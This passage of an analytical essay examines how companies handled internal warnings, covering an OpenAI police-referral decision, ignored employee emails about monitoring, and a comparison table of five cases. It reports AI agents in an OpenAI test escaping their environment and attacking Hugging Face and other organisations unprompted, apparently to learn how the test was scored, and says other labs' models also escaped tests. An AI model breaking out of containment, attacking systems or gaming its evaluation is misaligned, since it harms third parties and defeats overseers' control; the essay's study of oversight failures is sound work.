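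The number of referrals that OpenAI considers and rejects is not public, so nobody outside the company can say how unusual this account looked. A dozen people discussed it, which suggests it was more worrying than most.

The police already knew the attacker. Officers had been to the home several times over mental health concerns and had once temporarily removed guns from it. A report from OpenAI might have prompted them to look again, or they might have done no more than before. OpenAI could not have known this history when it made its decision, but the police could have considered it alongside OpenAI's report, which is a good reason to refer borderline cases to them.

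The leaders' decision was defensible under the rule they had, but the rule is easier to criticise because it seems to have been written for emergencies. A company could add a step for cases that are credible but not imminent, such as referring them to an outside threat assessment specialist, who could decide whether to involve the police.

### Two emails about monitoring

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents. The agents broke out of their test environment and, from 11 to 13 July, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They also attacked other organisations. Nobody had told them to. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably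 responsible.

Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response. The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, published in September 2026, is based partly on messages its reporters saw.

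The newspaper does not name the executives who replied. Employees told it that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. The warning still reached people who could have acted on it, but they set it aside to meet a deadline.

Outside researchers met similar resistance. When the security company Hacktron showed in July that it could break into OpenAI's systems, Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that Hacktron's researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, a report from the Objective-See Foundation about a flaw that exposed users' chat logs made no progress until one of the foundation's analysts contacted Stuckey and friends at OpenAI. Both cases suggest that the two employees' experience was part of a wider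 pattern, though neither concerned the monitoring of AI agents.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company took all security concerns seriously, had internal channels for them and recognised "a need to move faster". He did not dispute the emails in the statements the newspaper quotes. OpenAI has since tightened its monitoring and slowed some of its work. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

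The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, and the employees who spoke to the newspaper were evidently unhappy with the company. Two of them said colleagues had raised concerns about security gaps for months. Security staff at any fast-growing company complain about gaps, and most gaps never lead to an attack. By July, the executives may have heard many warnings and seen no harm follow from any of them.

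That would be a reason to check the warning quickly before setting it aside. As reported, the executives replied about the schedule and did not argue that the monitoring was good enough or that the danger was small. A decision that turns out badly can still have been reasonable, but only if the people making it considered the risk. Nothing in the reported exchange suggests that they did, though a fuller record of the emails might show otherwise.

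Better monitoring would probably have shortened the attack, though it might not have kept the agents inside their test environment. OpenAI discovered the July attack a week after it ended, whereas the alert in September came within 15 minutes. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other systems without the companies' knowledge, so OpenAI's executives could have believed, perhaps correctly, that their precautions were normal for the industry.

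### Sorting the failures

| Case | Who decided | Where the warning failed | Was the decision reasonable at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's ranking formula | Zuckerberg | Engagement outweighed it | Doubtful by April 2020, when tests had shown that a remedy worked |
| GPT-4o update | OpenAI, which named no one | Good user tests outweighed it; part of it may not have arrived | An understandable mistake, though a short delay was possible |
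| Meta's chatbot rules | Several departments, and apparently Zuckerberg | The written rules allowed the conduct | No, as far as children were concerned |
| Tumbler Ridge account | OpenAI's leaders | The rule on referrals allowed silence; plaintiffs blame concern for the company's image | Defensible under the rule, which was too narrow |
| Monitoring at OpenAI | Unnamed executives | They set it aside for a deadline | No, if the reported reply is complete |

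None of the five cases clearly involves a warning that did not arrive, but such failures could easily be the most common kind. If a manager talks an engineer out of reporting a problem, no executive writes a memo about it, and a reporter who later obtains the executives' emails will find nothing. The gap in Anthropic's filters for contractors lasted eleven months without any known warning.

Facebook and OpenAI both had precise daily figures for what users liked and only memos or impressions about harm. An executive who compares the two when a launch is already waiting will tend to trust the figures. Companies could make the comparison fairer by agreeing, before they see the results, how large a drop in those figures they would accept for a given reduction in harm. Facebook could have decided, for example, to give up 1% of interactions for a 10% fall in false posts. Stepanov would then have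 had to show only that her remedy met those terms.

A better reporting channel would have done little about Meta's rules or OpenAI's threshold, because the people in charge could point to a written policy that permitted what they did. Somebody has to be able to challenge the policy itself, so every few months a company could ask people who did not write its rules to review real cases that fell just within the limits and say which ones they would be ashamed to defend in public.

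To correct properly for hindsight, a company would have to record every serious warning when it arrives, including the ones it rejects, and check a year later which came true. Suppose 200 warnings arrive in a year and 10 prove right. An executive who dismissed them all would be right 95% of the time, but if each of the 10 harms costs $50 million, the company would lose $500 million. Acting on all 200 warnings, at $1 million each, would cost $200 million. Warnings the company acted on would be the hardest to judge, because when no harm follows, the warning may have been wrong or the remedy may have worked.
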